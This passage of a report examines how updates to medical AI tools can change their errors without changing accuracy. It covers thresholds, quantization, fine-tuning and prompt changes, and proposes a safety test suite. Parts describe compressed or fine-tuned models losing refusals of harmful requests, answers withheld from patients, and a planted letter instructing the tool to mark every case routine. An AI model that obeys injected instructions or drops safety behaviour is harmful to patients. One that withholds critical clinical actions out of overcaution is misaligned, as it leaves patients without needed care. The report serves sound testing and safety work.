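A small comparison of versions found a more mundane cause of omissions, blank answers. In one run of the benchmark, GPT-4o returned none. GPT-5.2 returned blanks for 73 of 220 prompts in a doctor's words, but for none of the 220 in a patient's words. Nearly all the blanks had used up the 2,048 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) that Gringras allowed for each answer, but he could not establish why no text appeared. GPT-5.4 had the same problem. A vendor that switched from GPT-4o to either of these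 models and kept such a limit could have sent GPs blank answers.

### A moved decision threshold

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients need an urgent referral. The table shows two versions of the referral-advice tool with the same accuracy. The second version has a stricter urgency cut-off.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed urgent cases | Needless referrals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 90% | 10 | 90 | 90% |
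| After | 80% | 91.1% | 20 | 80 | 90% |

The second version misses twice as many urgent cases. Its accuracy stays the same because there are nine non-urgent patients for every urgent one, so a 1.1 percentage point rise in specificity offsets a 10 point fall in sensitivity.

This can happen even if nobody changes the cut-off. If a new model's scores run slightly lower than the old one's, the same cut-off of 0.70 becomes stricter. The vendor would have to choose a new cut-off to keep the old balance.

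In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial system for reading mammograms, on 117,709 past screening examinations in Norway. The newer version was better overall at distinguishing examinations with cancer from those without. It also gave fewer examinations the lowest score, 1 (9.0%, down from 12.2%), and slightly more the highest, 10 (10.7%, up from 10.1%). If a screening programme had one radiologist instead of two read the examinations that scored 1, about a quarter fewer examinations would be read by a single radiologist after the update.

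The study also included 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a screening round had missed them. The old version gave the top score to 90 of them and the new version to 89. But 23 cancers had moved up to the top score and 24 had dropped out of it, so the update changed whether almost a quarter of the 200 got the top score. A new cut-off alone would not reverse all of these moves, because the ranking of patients changed as well as the distribution of scores. The comparison was retrospective, so it does not show what would have happened to the women if radiologists had used either version.

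A cut-off can also go out of date while the model stays the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated version 1.2 of Google's mammography system in the British National Health Service (NHS), first on 115,973 past mammograms and then, without affecting care, on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the cut-off needed recalibrating. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* indicates that new equipment can have a similar effect.

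A system that returns only text has no numerical cut-off to adjust, but training can still make it more or less likely to recommend urgent action. A new prompt or workflow can do the same, as studies of clinical note-writing in the next section show.

### Compression

Running a large model is expensive, so companies often compress it. The most common method is quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16. A compressed model is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for the original.

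In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization methods on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one method, which kept 8 bits per weight, caused almost no flips. Larger models flipped less, though Llama 2 70B still changed 3% to 8% of its answers at 4 bits. On school maths problems, which need several steps, 12% to 30% of answers flipped.

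Compression corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils because the model's wrong answers are easier to change than its right ones. Compression adds small errors to the probabilities the model gives each option. These errors can swap the top two options if they have 40% and 38%, but not if they have 90% and 5%. The margin between the top two tends to be narrower when the model is wrong. On a test of academic knowledge, Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.43 when it was wrong and 0.76 when it was right. One 4-bit method therefore changed 13.2% of its wrong answers but only 5.0% of its right ones. With four options, a wrong answer that changes has at least roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming right, so gains and losses nearly cancel out.

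Errors in longer texts may not cancel out as neatly. Dutta and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade two-part conversations and found that models with many flips did significantly worse than the original models. The referral-advice tool is likely to have narrow margins in ambiguous cases, such as a patient with a new headache but no jaw pain. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes earlier research that similarly found disproportionate damage in cases where the full model already had low confidence.

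Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with the originals to find a way to predict the number of changes. The best predictor was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If it averages 0.03, the model's first choice of token changes at about 3% of positions. Total variation predicts how many tokens change, not whether answers get worse, and a vendor needs the model's output probabilities to calculate it.

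Some flips after compression have other causes. Restarting the software, changing the program that runs the model or processing requests in different batches can also change answers, so *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measures the background rate of flips separately. A tester who skips this step may blame the wrong part of the update.

Compression can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests while its writing quality appears unchanged. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of six small models and various numerical formats. In nine of them, a standard quality score held steady or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the quality score rose by 8.5 points. Two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, accounted for seven of the nine cases. Some milder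 formats changed refusals by less than 3 points, so the choice of method matters. The largest models had about 7 billion parameters. LLM judges did the grading, but replacing the judge on a large sample did not overturn any of the nine results.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The referral-advice vendor might do this with several thousand good referral letters, so the tool's advice follows the local style. None of the letters would be harmful, but the training could still weaken safety behaviour that the AI company built in.

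Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that even common, harmless datasets could have this effect, though to a lesser extent than harmful ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews later studies that found the same problem, along with several proposed explanations. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. If a model has learned to begin "I can't help with that", the rest of the refusal follows. Fine-tuning on letters that go straight to the advice could make that opening less likely. Other studies suggest that safety behaviour depends on a small share of the weights, which further training can easily disturb, or that fine-tuning moves a model back towards behaviour learned in its much larger initial training.

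Kadadekar's results on compression are consistent with the first explanation. Models that lost more refusals also tended to lose their standard refusal openings. But the internal pattern associated with refusing stayed almost the same in every compressed model whose internals Kadadekar examined.

Research on fine-tuning suggests the same. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can still read from a model's internal activity whether a request is harmful, even as the model refuses less often. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also treats the problem as a failure of routing, the connection between recognising a dangerous request and refusing it. If that is right, fine-tuning weakens this connection but leaves recognition largely intact. A vendor would then have to test how the model responds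 to dangerous requests, not just whether it can identify them.

These studies concern requests that a model should refuse, such as help with a crime. They do not show that fine-tuning also weakens clinical caution, such as asking for missing information before suggesting an insulin dose. That inference is plausible because refusal and caution both depend on the model not giving a direct answer.

### What the vendor can see

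| Cause | Evidence that it changes errors | Can the vendor see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Demonstrated in controlled experiments, mostly on image classifiers and small language models | It may see a new model name, but not the data or random values |
| Preference training that punishes wrong statements | The incentive follows from the arithmetic; its effect on medical omissions is inferred | No, unless the AI company describes its ratings |
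| Moved threshold | Demonstrated by arithmetic and by changed scores in mammography | Yes, if the system returns a score and the vendor has cases with known answers |
| Compression | Demonstrated on open models | Yes, if the vendor does it; otherwise only if the AI company discloses it |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Demonstrated for refusals of harmful requests; inferred for clinical caution | Yes, if the vendor does it; otherwise seldom |

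Version pinning should rule out unannounced retraining or compression of the model. But when the vendor moves to a new model, the training data, ratings and numerical format may all have changed, and the vendor sees only their combined effect.

The vendor can at least separate the AI company's changes from its own by running the new model with the old prompt, cut-off and output limit, then changing one setting at a time. If the tool returns urgency scores, the vendor can also try a range of cut-offs on the same test cases. If one cut-off restores the old results for nearly every patient, the scores have mainly shifted up or down. If the totals return to normal but different patients are now missed, the new model ranks patients differently, so changing the cut-off won't restore the old results.

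## What have studies of medical AI found before and after a change?

Researchers have compared medical AI systems before and after changes to their prompts, workflows, retrieval sources and models. Some changes reduced every kind of error, some increased nearly every kind, and some reduced one kind while increasing another. Researchers made almost all of these comparisons before release or on past cases, so they measured how a change affected the output but not what happened to patients.

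### Eighteen tests of one note-writing system

The most detailed comparison comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), who all worked for Tortus AI, a company that makes software for drafting clinical notes from consultations. Their paper, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, reports 18 experiments with 25 consultations each. Most ran the same version of GPT-4 on transcripts of mock GP consultations and varied the prompt or the workflow steps. In experiment 17, doctors wrote the notes themselves, and experiment 18 used a different set of transcripts.

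Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript to find hallucinations, and every sentence of the transcript against the note to find omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), and relevant information missing from the note in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, because 44% of them were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. That is true per error, but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations.

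The table shows five of the experiments. Each row covers 25 notes.

| Experiment | What it tested | Major omissions | Minor omissions | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A structured prompt | 24 | 114 | 4 |
| 5 | Extracting a list of facts first, then writing the note | 47 | 188 | 25 |
| 8 | A revised structured prompt | 10 | 74 | 1 |
| 6 | Filling in fixed fields for an electronic record | 61 | 130 | At most 4 |
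| 11 | The same, with a revised prompt | 0 | 54 | 2 |

Each experiment used only 25 notes, so a small difference, such as that between 1 major hallucination in experiment 8 and 2 in experiment 11, could easily be due to chance. The rise from 4 to 25 is much harder to explain by chance.

### When everything improved

Between experiments 3 and 8, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. The older prompt told the model that every decision was "life or death" and asked for very concise notes. The newer prompt dropped that warning and gave specific instructions, including to write highly detailed notes, record important negative findings like the absence of fever, and always state whether the patient had drug allergies. Similar instructions helped the version that fills in fixed fields. Between experiments 6 and 11, its major omissions fell from 61 to 0 and its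 total hallucinations from 4 to 3.

It is not clear which instructions helped, because several changed at once. The team also kept revising its prompts on the same 25 consultations, so the final prompt may work better on those than on new ones. Zero major omissions in 25 notes is therefore a good result for that test, but not a reliable estimate of how often major omissions would occur in a clinic.

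*Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management* (Eroğlu and Eroğlu, 2026), a study of cervical screening, found a similar all-round improvement. It tested GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 on 60 synthetic cases of women with abnormal screening results. One prompt gave only the case. The other also named the American guideline, told the model to apply its risk-based approach and asked for a structured answer. Each model answered every case three times with each prompt, giving 540 answers per prompt. The table shows the number of unsafe major errors, meaning recommendations wrong enough to risk real harm.

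| Type of error | Plain prompt | Guideline prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting or delaying a needed examination or treatment | 48 | 17 |
| Misreading the type of virus | 29 | 19 |
| Ignoring the patient's history | 26 | 11 |
| Recommending unnecessary procedures | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 118 | 47 |

Every type of error was less common with the guideline prompt than with the plain prompt, but misreading the type of virus rose from a quarter of the errors to 40%, making it the most common error.

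The benefit of the guideline prompt also depended on the model. With the prompt, GPT-5.3 made no unsafe errors and Gemini made two, but DeepSeek still made 45. DeepSeek improved on 13 of the 60 cases and got worse on 4. A vendor that tested the prompt on GPT-5.3 could not assume it would work as well after a switch to DeepSeek.

The two doctors who graded the answers had helped write the cases and the answer key. They did not know which model or prompt produced each answer, although they may sometimes have recognised a model's style. The cases included unusually many difficult decisions, so the error rates are not estimates of how often these models would fail in an ordinary screening clinic.

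Replacing the model can also improve results in every area tested. In the Swedish tests by Moëll and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored higher than the earlier GPT-4o on all four sets of questions. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.6% in emergency medicine and from 88.9% to 95.1% in general medicine. Accuracy scores do not show whether the remaining mistakes were more or less dangerous.

### When nearly everything worsened

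In experiment 5, Asgari and colleagues had the model extract a list of facts from the transcript and then write the note from that list, rather than directly from the transcript. Compared with experiment 3, major omissions rose from 24 to 47, major hallucinations from 4 to 25 and minor hallucinations from 5 to 29. A likely reason is that the second step could not restore anything the first had dropped or distorted, although the researchers did not test this.

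The team judged the increase too large for the change to be useful and did not advance it to a clinical safety assessment. This is good evidence that a plausible improvement can do serious damage and that testing before release can catch it. Every count of errors rose, however, so this is not a case of errors changing while accuracy held steady.

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious decline when they tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. A radiologist marked which wrong options could lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement if a doctor acted on them. Choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error. As a check, a second radiologist who was not involved in the study labelled all the options again.

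In one condition, the models received a short explanation that a clinician had written to support the right answer. In another, the researchers added one distracting or partly conflicting sentence to it. Average accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.5%, and high-risk errors rose by about a third, from 2.6% to 3.5% of all answers.

The models also became more consistent in their high-risk errors after Wind and colleagues added the sentence. The researchers measured confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the model chose the same option. Average confidence in high-risk errors rose from 85.4% to 88.3%. A vendor that used consistency to decide which answers a doctor should check would therefore have been slightly less likely to catch these errors.

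For the referral-advice tool, the equivalent would be an update that added one misleading passage to the guideline library. The experiment was artificial, since no real library contains an explanation written to match each question's answer. But it shows that a small drop in accuracy, which a vendor might dismiss as random variation, can come with a proportionally larger rise in dangerous mistakes.

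### When one error fell while another rose

Experiments 1 and 8 by Asgari and colleagues come closest to an update of a product in use, because experiment 1 used a prompt already in the company's product. The revised prompt in experiment 8 reduced major and minor omissions but slightly increased hallucinations. Most of the additional hallucinations were minor, so the change was probably an improvement overall, but a company that tracked only hallucinations would have concluded that the new prompt was worse.

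In experiment 17, the model's notes contained slightly fewer hallucinations than the doctors' notes but more omissions. A clinic that switched from doctors' notes to the model's might see fewer invented details and more missing ones, even before the model's first update.

#### Discharge summaries for newborns

*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a system that writes discharge summaries for babies leaving neonatal intensive care. The system sends information from the records of a hospital in India to GPT-4o mini. Over 15 rounds, the team revised the prompts using lists of what earlier versions had left out, without retraining the model.

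Omissions fell from 2.484 to 1.807 per patient, while contradictions of the medical record stayed at 0.095. Statements without support in the record fell from 0.095 to 0.072, but this could have been chance. Only omissions clearly declined, which fits the method, because the feedback concerned omissions. However, across all 401 babies in the main evaluation, the system omitted 2.519 items per patient, about as many as in the first round of revisions, so the improvement may not fully extend to other patients.

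The researchers also compared the output at successive stages of the system. The accuracy scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and the errors are averages per patient.

| Stage | Accuracy | Omissions | Contradictions | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general prompt for the whole summary | 0.858 | 5.12 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| A separate prompt for each section | 0.953 | 3.00 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
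| Filling gaps from related sections | 0.961 | 2.76 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Final summary in a standard template | 0.956 | 3.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Moving from one general prompt to separate prompts raised accuracy and cut omissions, but contradictions more than doubled. The final step, putting the sections into a standard template, lowered the accuracy score by only 0.005 but increased omissions by 14%. Singh and colleagues note that the final summaries were slightly more compressed than the text from the previous stage. A vendor might regard such a step as only formatting and not test it for missing information.

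Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing omissions increasing while accuracy holds steady, but the evidence is weak. The rates are all multiples of 0.04, which suggests a sample of 25 patients. If so, omissions rose from 69 to 79, and contradictions had earlier risen from 4 to 9. The researchers do not report whether these differences are larger than chance would produce.

Another reason to doubt the results is that GPT-4o mini both wrote and graded the summaries. Clinicians designed and validated the 72-item rubric but did not score the summaries. The results for hallucinations are also inconsistent. According to the tables, the AI avoided them better than doctors did, but according to one passage in the discussion, it did worse.

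#### A better search with more dangerous errors

Wind and colleagues also compared ways of retrieving medical information. In standard retrieval, the software searched Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, and gave the model the passages it found. In agentic retrieval, a system searched and reasoned in several steps, then gave the model a structured report. The table shows averages for the 34 models, as percentages of all answers. Dangerous overconfidence means choosing a potentially harmful wrong option with a consistency score of at least 80% across repeated attempts.

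| | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | Agentic retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.5 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
| High-risk errors | 12.0 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| Dangerous overconfidence | 8.0 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Answers contradicting the clinician's explanation | 12.7 | 11.7 | 9.0 |

If a vendor upgraded from standard retrieval to the agentic system, accuracy would rise by 2.1 percentage points, and fewer answers would contradict the clinician's explanation. But high-risk errors would rise by 0.7 points and dangerous overconfidence by 2.3. High-risk errors would make up 47% of wrong answers, up from 40%.

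Whether an update looks safe can depend on the version it is compared with. For a vendor that started with no retrieval, the agentic system would improve accuracy and reduce high-risk errors. Average dangerous overconfidence would stay the same, although it fell in 14 of the 34 models and rose in 18.

The rise in high-risk errors is small, between one and two questions out of 200. All 34 models also received the same retrieved material for each question, so one poor report could cause errors in many of them at once, and their results are not 34 independent confirmations. Dangerous overconfidence rose more, by between four and five questions, and is the stronger reason for caution.

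#### Clinical cases and exam questions

In the tests by Moëll and colleagues, GPT-4o scored higher than the older GPT-4 Turbo on questions from the Swedish exam for doctors (83.2%, up from 79.1%), but lower in general medicine (88.9%, down from 93.1%) and emergency medicine (90.5%, down from 93.1%). The total score fell by about 10 points, mostly because of the unreliable yes/no/maybe questions. Without that set, accuracy fell by only about one point. GPT-4o answered about 22 more exam questions correctly, but about 40 fewer questions about clinical cases. The later Claude 3.5 release also improved on the exam questions (86.0%, up from 83.7%) but did worse on both sets of clinical cases.

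Some of these differences may come from formatting. Moëll and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model chose the right option but left out its letter or added an explanation. They argue that unexpected formats could confuse staff in an emergency. This standard is reasonable for a product, but it makes it harder to tell whether a new model has less medical knowledge or just follows the requested format less closely.

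The same dispute arose over an influential early comparison of ChatGPT versions. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June releases of the models behind ChatGPT and reported large changes in behaviour. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Critics objected that the study confused format with ability, because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code and the test ran those marks as part of the program. This criticism weakens the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. But the change would still have broken software that relied on the old format, which could have harmed users.

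### Updates to a mammography reader and to the machine

For imaging, the most useful evidence compares two versions of one commercial product on the same patients. Larsen and colleagues, who found almost no net change for interval cancers in their study of Transpara, also looked at 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The old version gave 642 of them the top risk score, and the new version gave it to 689. The update moved 58 cancers up to the top score and 11 below it. For 3 of those 11, both radiologists had judged the suspicion of cancer to be at least intermediate.

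The new version also gave the top score to more women without cancer. Excluding known cancers, the old version gave the top score to 11,231 examinations and the new one to 11,827, an increase of 596. That is about 13 more examinations without a known cancer for each additional screen-detected cancer. Among 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled because of a false alarm, the number with the top score rose from 774 to 963.

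Whether this change is worthwhile depends on how a screening programme uses the score. If a top score only prompts a reading by a second radiologist, the main drawback is the extra reading time. If it leads directly to a recall, more women will go through needless tests and worry. The benefit is also uncertain, because radiologists had already found all 737 cancers without the AI. The interval cancers, which screening had missed, are a better test of whether the update would find additional disease, and the update brought no net gain in detecting them.

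The study covers one product and images from one manufacturer's machines. Larsen and colleagues cite only one earlier study of successive versions of a mammography model, so it is not known how typical these results are.

An upgrade to the X-ray machines can also shift an AI reader's results. Researchers ran a commercial AI reader on past mammograms from a screening service in north-east Scotland, where four X-ray machines had received a software upgrade on different dates. With the same cut-off throughout, the AI would have recalled 8% to 13% of women in a typical month before the upgrade and 24% to 39% after it. The AI's recall rate jumped on each machine after that machine was upgraded, while the radiologists' rate changed little, so a change in the women or their health is unlikely to explain the jump. The AI needed a separate cut-off for each version of the machines' software.

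In this case the AI's vendor had changed nothing, so even perfect testing of the vendor's own releases would not have caught the problem. A hospital can find such a change only if its staff monitor the AI's recall rate or know to re-test the AI after upgrading other equipment.

### Why a silent failure in live use would rarely come to light

None of these studies documents a medical product in live use whose omissions rose after an update while its accuracy held steady. The closest evidence is the formatting step in the newborn study, which took place in a test, and the changes in accuracy and high-risk errors on the radiology questions. But the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such failures do not happen, because they would be hard to notice and harder to prove.

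An incomplete answer can look complete, so finding omissions takes deliberate checking. Asgari and colleagues had doctors check almost 50,000 transcript sentences, which few clinics could do routinely.

Incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap. Suppose a group of clinics uses the referral-advice tool for 200 patients a month, of whom 20 need an urgent referral. An update raises the share of urgent referrals that the tool omits from 10% to 20%, or from two a month to four. If the GPs catch half of these, the number they miss rises from one a month to two. If one in ten of those leads to a report that mentions the tool, the clinics would see about one report every five months instead of one every ten. Nobody could tell from a year of such reports that the tool had become twice as likely to miss an urgent case.

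Even a clear rise in missed cases would not prove that the update caused it. The clinics might have started seeing sicker patients, or the GPs might have relied more on the tool. Running both versions on the same cases would separate these explanations, but after a live update the old version may no longer be available.

The vendor is usually best placed to compare a model's errors before and after an update, because it has the test results, the dates of its updates and sometimes both versions. If it finds a problem before release, it can fix or abandon the change without telling anyone outside the company. Tortus AI published the results of its failed experiment, but other companies have little incentive to do the same. A vendor that discovers a rise in omissions after release has even less reason to publish, since it could be sued or lose customers.

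## What should a safety test suite cover after a change?

To find a rise in omissions before release, a vendor needs a safety test suite, which is a fixed set of cases with agreed standards for a good answer. The vendor runs the suite on every new version and compares the results with those of the reference version, the version used as the standard for later ones. For the referral-advice tool, most cases would look like the questions GPs send, and specialists would set the standards for a good answer.

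### When to run the whole suite

Repeating every test after every change would be safest, but it would take a lot of clinicians' time. In *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) propose a re-testing rule for AI systems that give dietary advice, as part of the VALID-Diet framework. They consider partial re-testing defensible only when a change is isolated and cannot alter the logic of clinical decisions. After a change to the model, prompt, guidelines, retrieval, safety rules, workflow or target population, the developer should repeat every stage of testing that the change affects. If the change alters the decision logic or the level of risk, it should repeat all the stages, which can include studies of professionals and patients as well as test cases.

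The table applies this rule to the referral-advice tool.

| Change | What to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New foundation model, system prompt or decoding settings | The whole suite | Any part of the advice could change |
| Use by patients, with no doctor checking the advice | The whole suite, plus new cases and a study of users | The same error could do more harm |
| Use for children | The whole suite, plus new cases | The dangers and the right answers differ |
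| New edition of one guideline | Cases the guideline covers, unsupported statements and the assembled product | The software may retrieve different passages |
| New urgency cut-off | All escalation cases, with results by patient group | Only the decision to refer should change |
| New colours on the results page | A check of the screen | The text stays the same |

A vendor can't easily know in advance that a change won't affect the advice. Even the formatting step in the newborn discharge summaries may have increased omissions. As a quick safeguard, the vendor can run a short core set of the most dangerous cases from each part of the suite after every change. If the results differ unexpectedly, the change was not isolated and the vendor should run the rest of the suite.

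VALID-Diet is an untested proposal from clinicians at one hospital in Beijing, and it states that its thresholds still need calibrating. But its rule sensibly requires the vendor to justify skipping a test.

### The blocks of the suite

| Block | What goes in | What to score | A silent change it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required actions | Cases with a list of actions that specialists agree on | Missing actions, by severity | Steroids disappear from the advice on giant cell arteritis |
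| Harmful or unsupported statements | Cases with a tempting wrong option, such as ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin | Harmful recommendations; claims that neither the record nor the guideline supports | The advice becomes more complete but mentions scans that never took place |
| Under- and over-escalation | Urgent, non-urgent and borderline cases | Missed urgent referrals and needless ones, separately | A stricter cut-off misses more urgent cases |
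| Past failures | Serious errors from earlier tests and from use | Whether each error returns | A new model brings back a fault that the old prompt had fixed |
| Patient groups | Pairs of cases that differ in one detail, such as age or first language | Whether the advice changes when it should, and only then | Missed referrals become concentrated among people over 75 |
| Reworded or incomplete input | Abbreviations, typing errors, irrelevant details, missing facts | Whether the advice stays safe | The tool misses an emergency when a GP pastes in a patient's own words |
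| Long conversations | Facts spread over several messages, corrections, a doctor who objects | Whether the final advice fits all the facts | Advice late in a conversation ignores a drug allergy from the first message |
| Admitting uncertainty | Cases that lack a fact needed for safe advice | Whether the tool asks for it | The tool starts giving insulin doses without asking for blood sugar readings |
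| Refusals and misuse | Proper requests that sound risky, and improper ones | Needless refusals and unsafe answers, separately | The tool stops helping doctors taper sedatives |
| Assembled product | The same cases, sent through the full software | What the GP sees on the screen | A length limit cuts off the last recommendation |

### Required actions

The best model for this block is NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. Three physicians picked 149 candidates from 4,356 electronic consultations, and specialists approved ten in each of ten specialties, such as cardiology and dermatology. The researchers changed details to keep the patients from being identified.

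The possible actions came from eight language models, which were asked for both good and bad recommendations on each case. Their 17,278 suggestions were merged into the final 4,249 options. Three physicians, including at least two specialists, then rated each option from 1 to 9, giving 12,747 ratings.

An answer should include the options rated 7 to 9. Omitting one is a mild error at 7, moderate at 8 and severe at 9. An answer should not recommend options rated 1 to 3, and doing so is a severe error at 1, moderate at 2 and mild at 3. Options in between do not count for or against it. The physicians could also mark options as equivalent, so an answer that recommends one suitable antibiotic does not lose marks for omitting an equivalent one. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

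NOHARM also includes an imaginary system that recommends nothing. This could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any AI system the researchers tested. The referral-advice vendor could add the same comparison to its suite to show how much harm a blank or evasive answer might do.

Gringras reports that omissions also accounted for most clinical errors (76.6%) in an earlier version of the study, which covered 31 models.

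NOHARM's list of options came from eight models available when the researchers built it, and its main score counts only recommendations that match an option. If a new model suggests something harmful that none of those eight suggested, the score may not reflect it. A vendor that copies this method should therefore have clinicians read the unmatched recommendations after a change of model and add the important ones to the list.

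### Missed and needless referrals

Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) shows why these two errors need separate scores. The benchmark gives a model the age, sex, symptoms and history of a synthetic patient, and the model decides whether to flag a dangerous condition. The main test has 640 serious cases and 260 benign ones. The table compares two of the 20 models, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

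| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases missed | 13 | 31 |
| Benign cases escalated | 105 | 80 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 118 | 111 |
| Accuracy | 86.9% | 87.7% |

If a vendor replaced GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini to save money, accuracy would rise slightly, but the number of missed serious cases would more than double. The benchmark's score would not make this obvious, even though it penalises a miss seven times as heavily as a needless escalation. GPT-5.2 scores 60.9 and GPT-5.4 mini scores 57.4, and their margins of error overlap widely.

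These are two models answering questions about synthetic patients, not two versions of a product in use. The models also have no examination findings or test results and cannot ask for more information. Still, the comparison shows that real models can produce the pattern in the imaginary flip table.

### Past failures

Software developers routinely keep a test for every fault they fix, because later changes often bring old faults back. The referral-advice vendor can likewise keep tests for serious errors found in earlier tests, complaints and incident reports. It should write several variants of each case, since a prompt can correct the error for one wording but not for others.

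Good results on these cases are weak evidence of how the tool will perform on new patients, because the vendor's staff adjusted the prompt until the tool passed them. Some cases should therefore stay hidden from the people who write the prompts. Wu and colleagues keep part of NOHARM private for a similar reason. To see whether they could detect cheating, they trained two models on the public cases. Both scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems they were evaluating showed this gap.

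### Patient groups and varied wording

Xu and colleagues recommend testing pairs of patient profiles that differ in one detail. For each pair, experts decide beforehand whether the advice should change and in which direction. If the woman with the headache and jaw pain were 34 instead of 74, the advice should change, because giant cell arteritis almost never occurs before 50. If the only difference were her first language, the urgency should stay the same.

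The vendor has to run each profile several times, because a language model can give different advice on the same case. A difference between two profiles matters only if it is larger than the differences between repeated runs of one profile.

Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested such pairs in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* and found that errors on fairness questions rose by 10% to 20% when they changed the patient's demographic details. Human reviewers found recommendations that had changed for no clinical reason, some of which the automated grader had missed.

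The test suite should also cover changes in wording. Wu and colleagues had specialists choose ten alterations to each of their 100 cases, such as an extra item of medical history, that should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the altered cases, but specialised medical tools that search reference sources declined less than general models did.

Typing errors seem to matter less than missing information. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) added typing errors, replaced words with similar-sounding ones, or deleted words. Performance held steady or improved in 151 of 270 comparisons, and deleting words reduced it the most. Their tasks, such as classifying medical abstracts, were simpler than giving referral advice, but the result suggests that a vendor with limited time should write more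 cases with missing facts and fewer with spelling mistakes.

The suite should also include some cases in a patient's own words, because GPs may paste in messages from patients, and tests that use only a doctor's wording can miss omissions in the answers. In IatroBench, Gringras marked the critical actions likely to conflict with a model's safety training, such as giving a schedule for reducing a sedative. Across five models, answers to doctors included 82.0% of these actions and answers to patients included 68.9%. For the other critical actions, the figures were almost the same, at 72.9% and 71.2%.

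### Conversations, uncertainty and refusals

The vendor has less guidance on testing long conversations, because NOHARM and MedSafe-Dx both test a single answer. It could take cases from the rest of the suite and spread the facts over several messages. In one, the GP might mention warfarin at the start and ask about pain relief ten messages later. In another, the GP might object to a correct urgent referral, to see whether the tool withdraws it. However, these cases may matter less than the single questions. When Wu and colleagues gave doctors an AI assistant for NOHARM cases, those who used it averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case.

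To test how the tool handles uncertainty, the vendor can leave out of a test question a fact that safe advice depends on. Xu and colleagues list several acceptable responses: asking for the missing fact, withholding specific advice, giving only general, low-risk information, or passing the case to a professional. IatroBench has six scenarios in which caution is correct. In one, someone asks for an insulin dose without saying how much one unit lowers their blood sugar.

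Unclear cases may be worth keeping in the test suite, even though vendors may be tempted to leave them out because experts disagree about them. Cortico Health Technologies set aside cases that didn't give enough information to determine the right answer. In an earlier sample, its reviewers judged 27.0% of model answers on such cases unsafe, compared with 14.8% on the cases it kept. The referral-advice vendor could keep cases like these and count asking for the missing test result as the right answer.

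The suite should test refusals with both proper and improper requests, because an update can make a model refuse too often or too rarely. Kadadekar's compressed models refused far fewer harmful requests, while GPT-5.2 returned blank answers to many of the doctors in IatroBench. For the referral-advice tool, proper requests might include how to reduce a sedative safely or manage an overdose, and improper ones might include inventing symptoms to move a patient up a waiting list. The vendor should also include a scanned letter with hidden instructions to call every case routine, since such instructions could come from outside the clinic.

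### The assembled product

A product can fail even if the rented model inside it passes every test. Wu and colleagues typed some of their cases into several clinical products by hand. Every product that they had also tested automatically through its API did worse when tested by hand. The two sets of tests took place up to two months apart, so updates in between may explain some of the difference.

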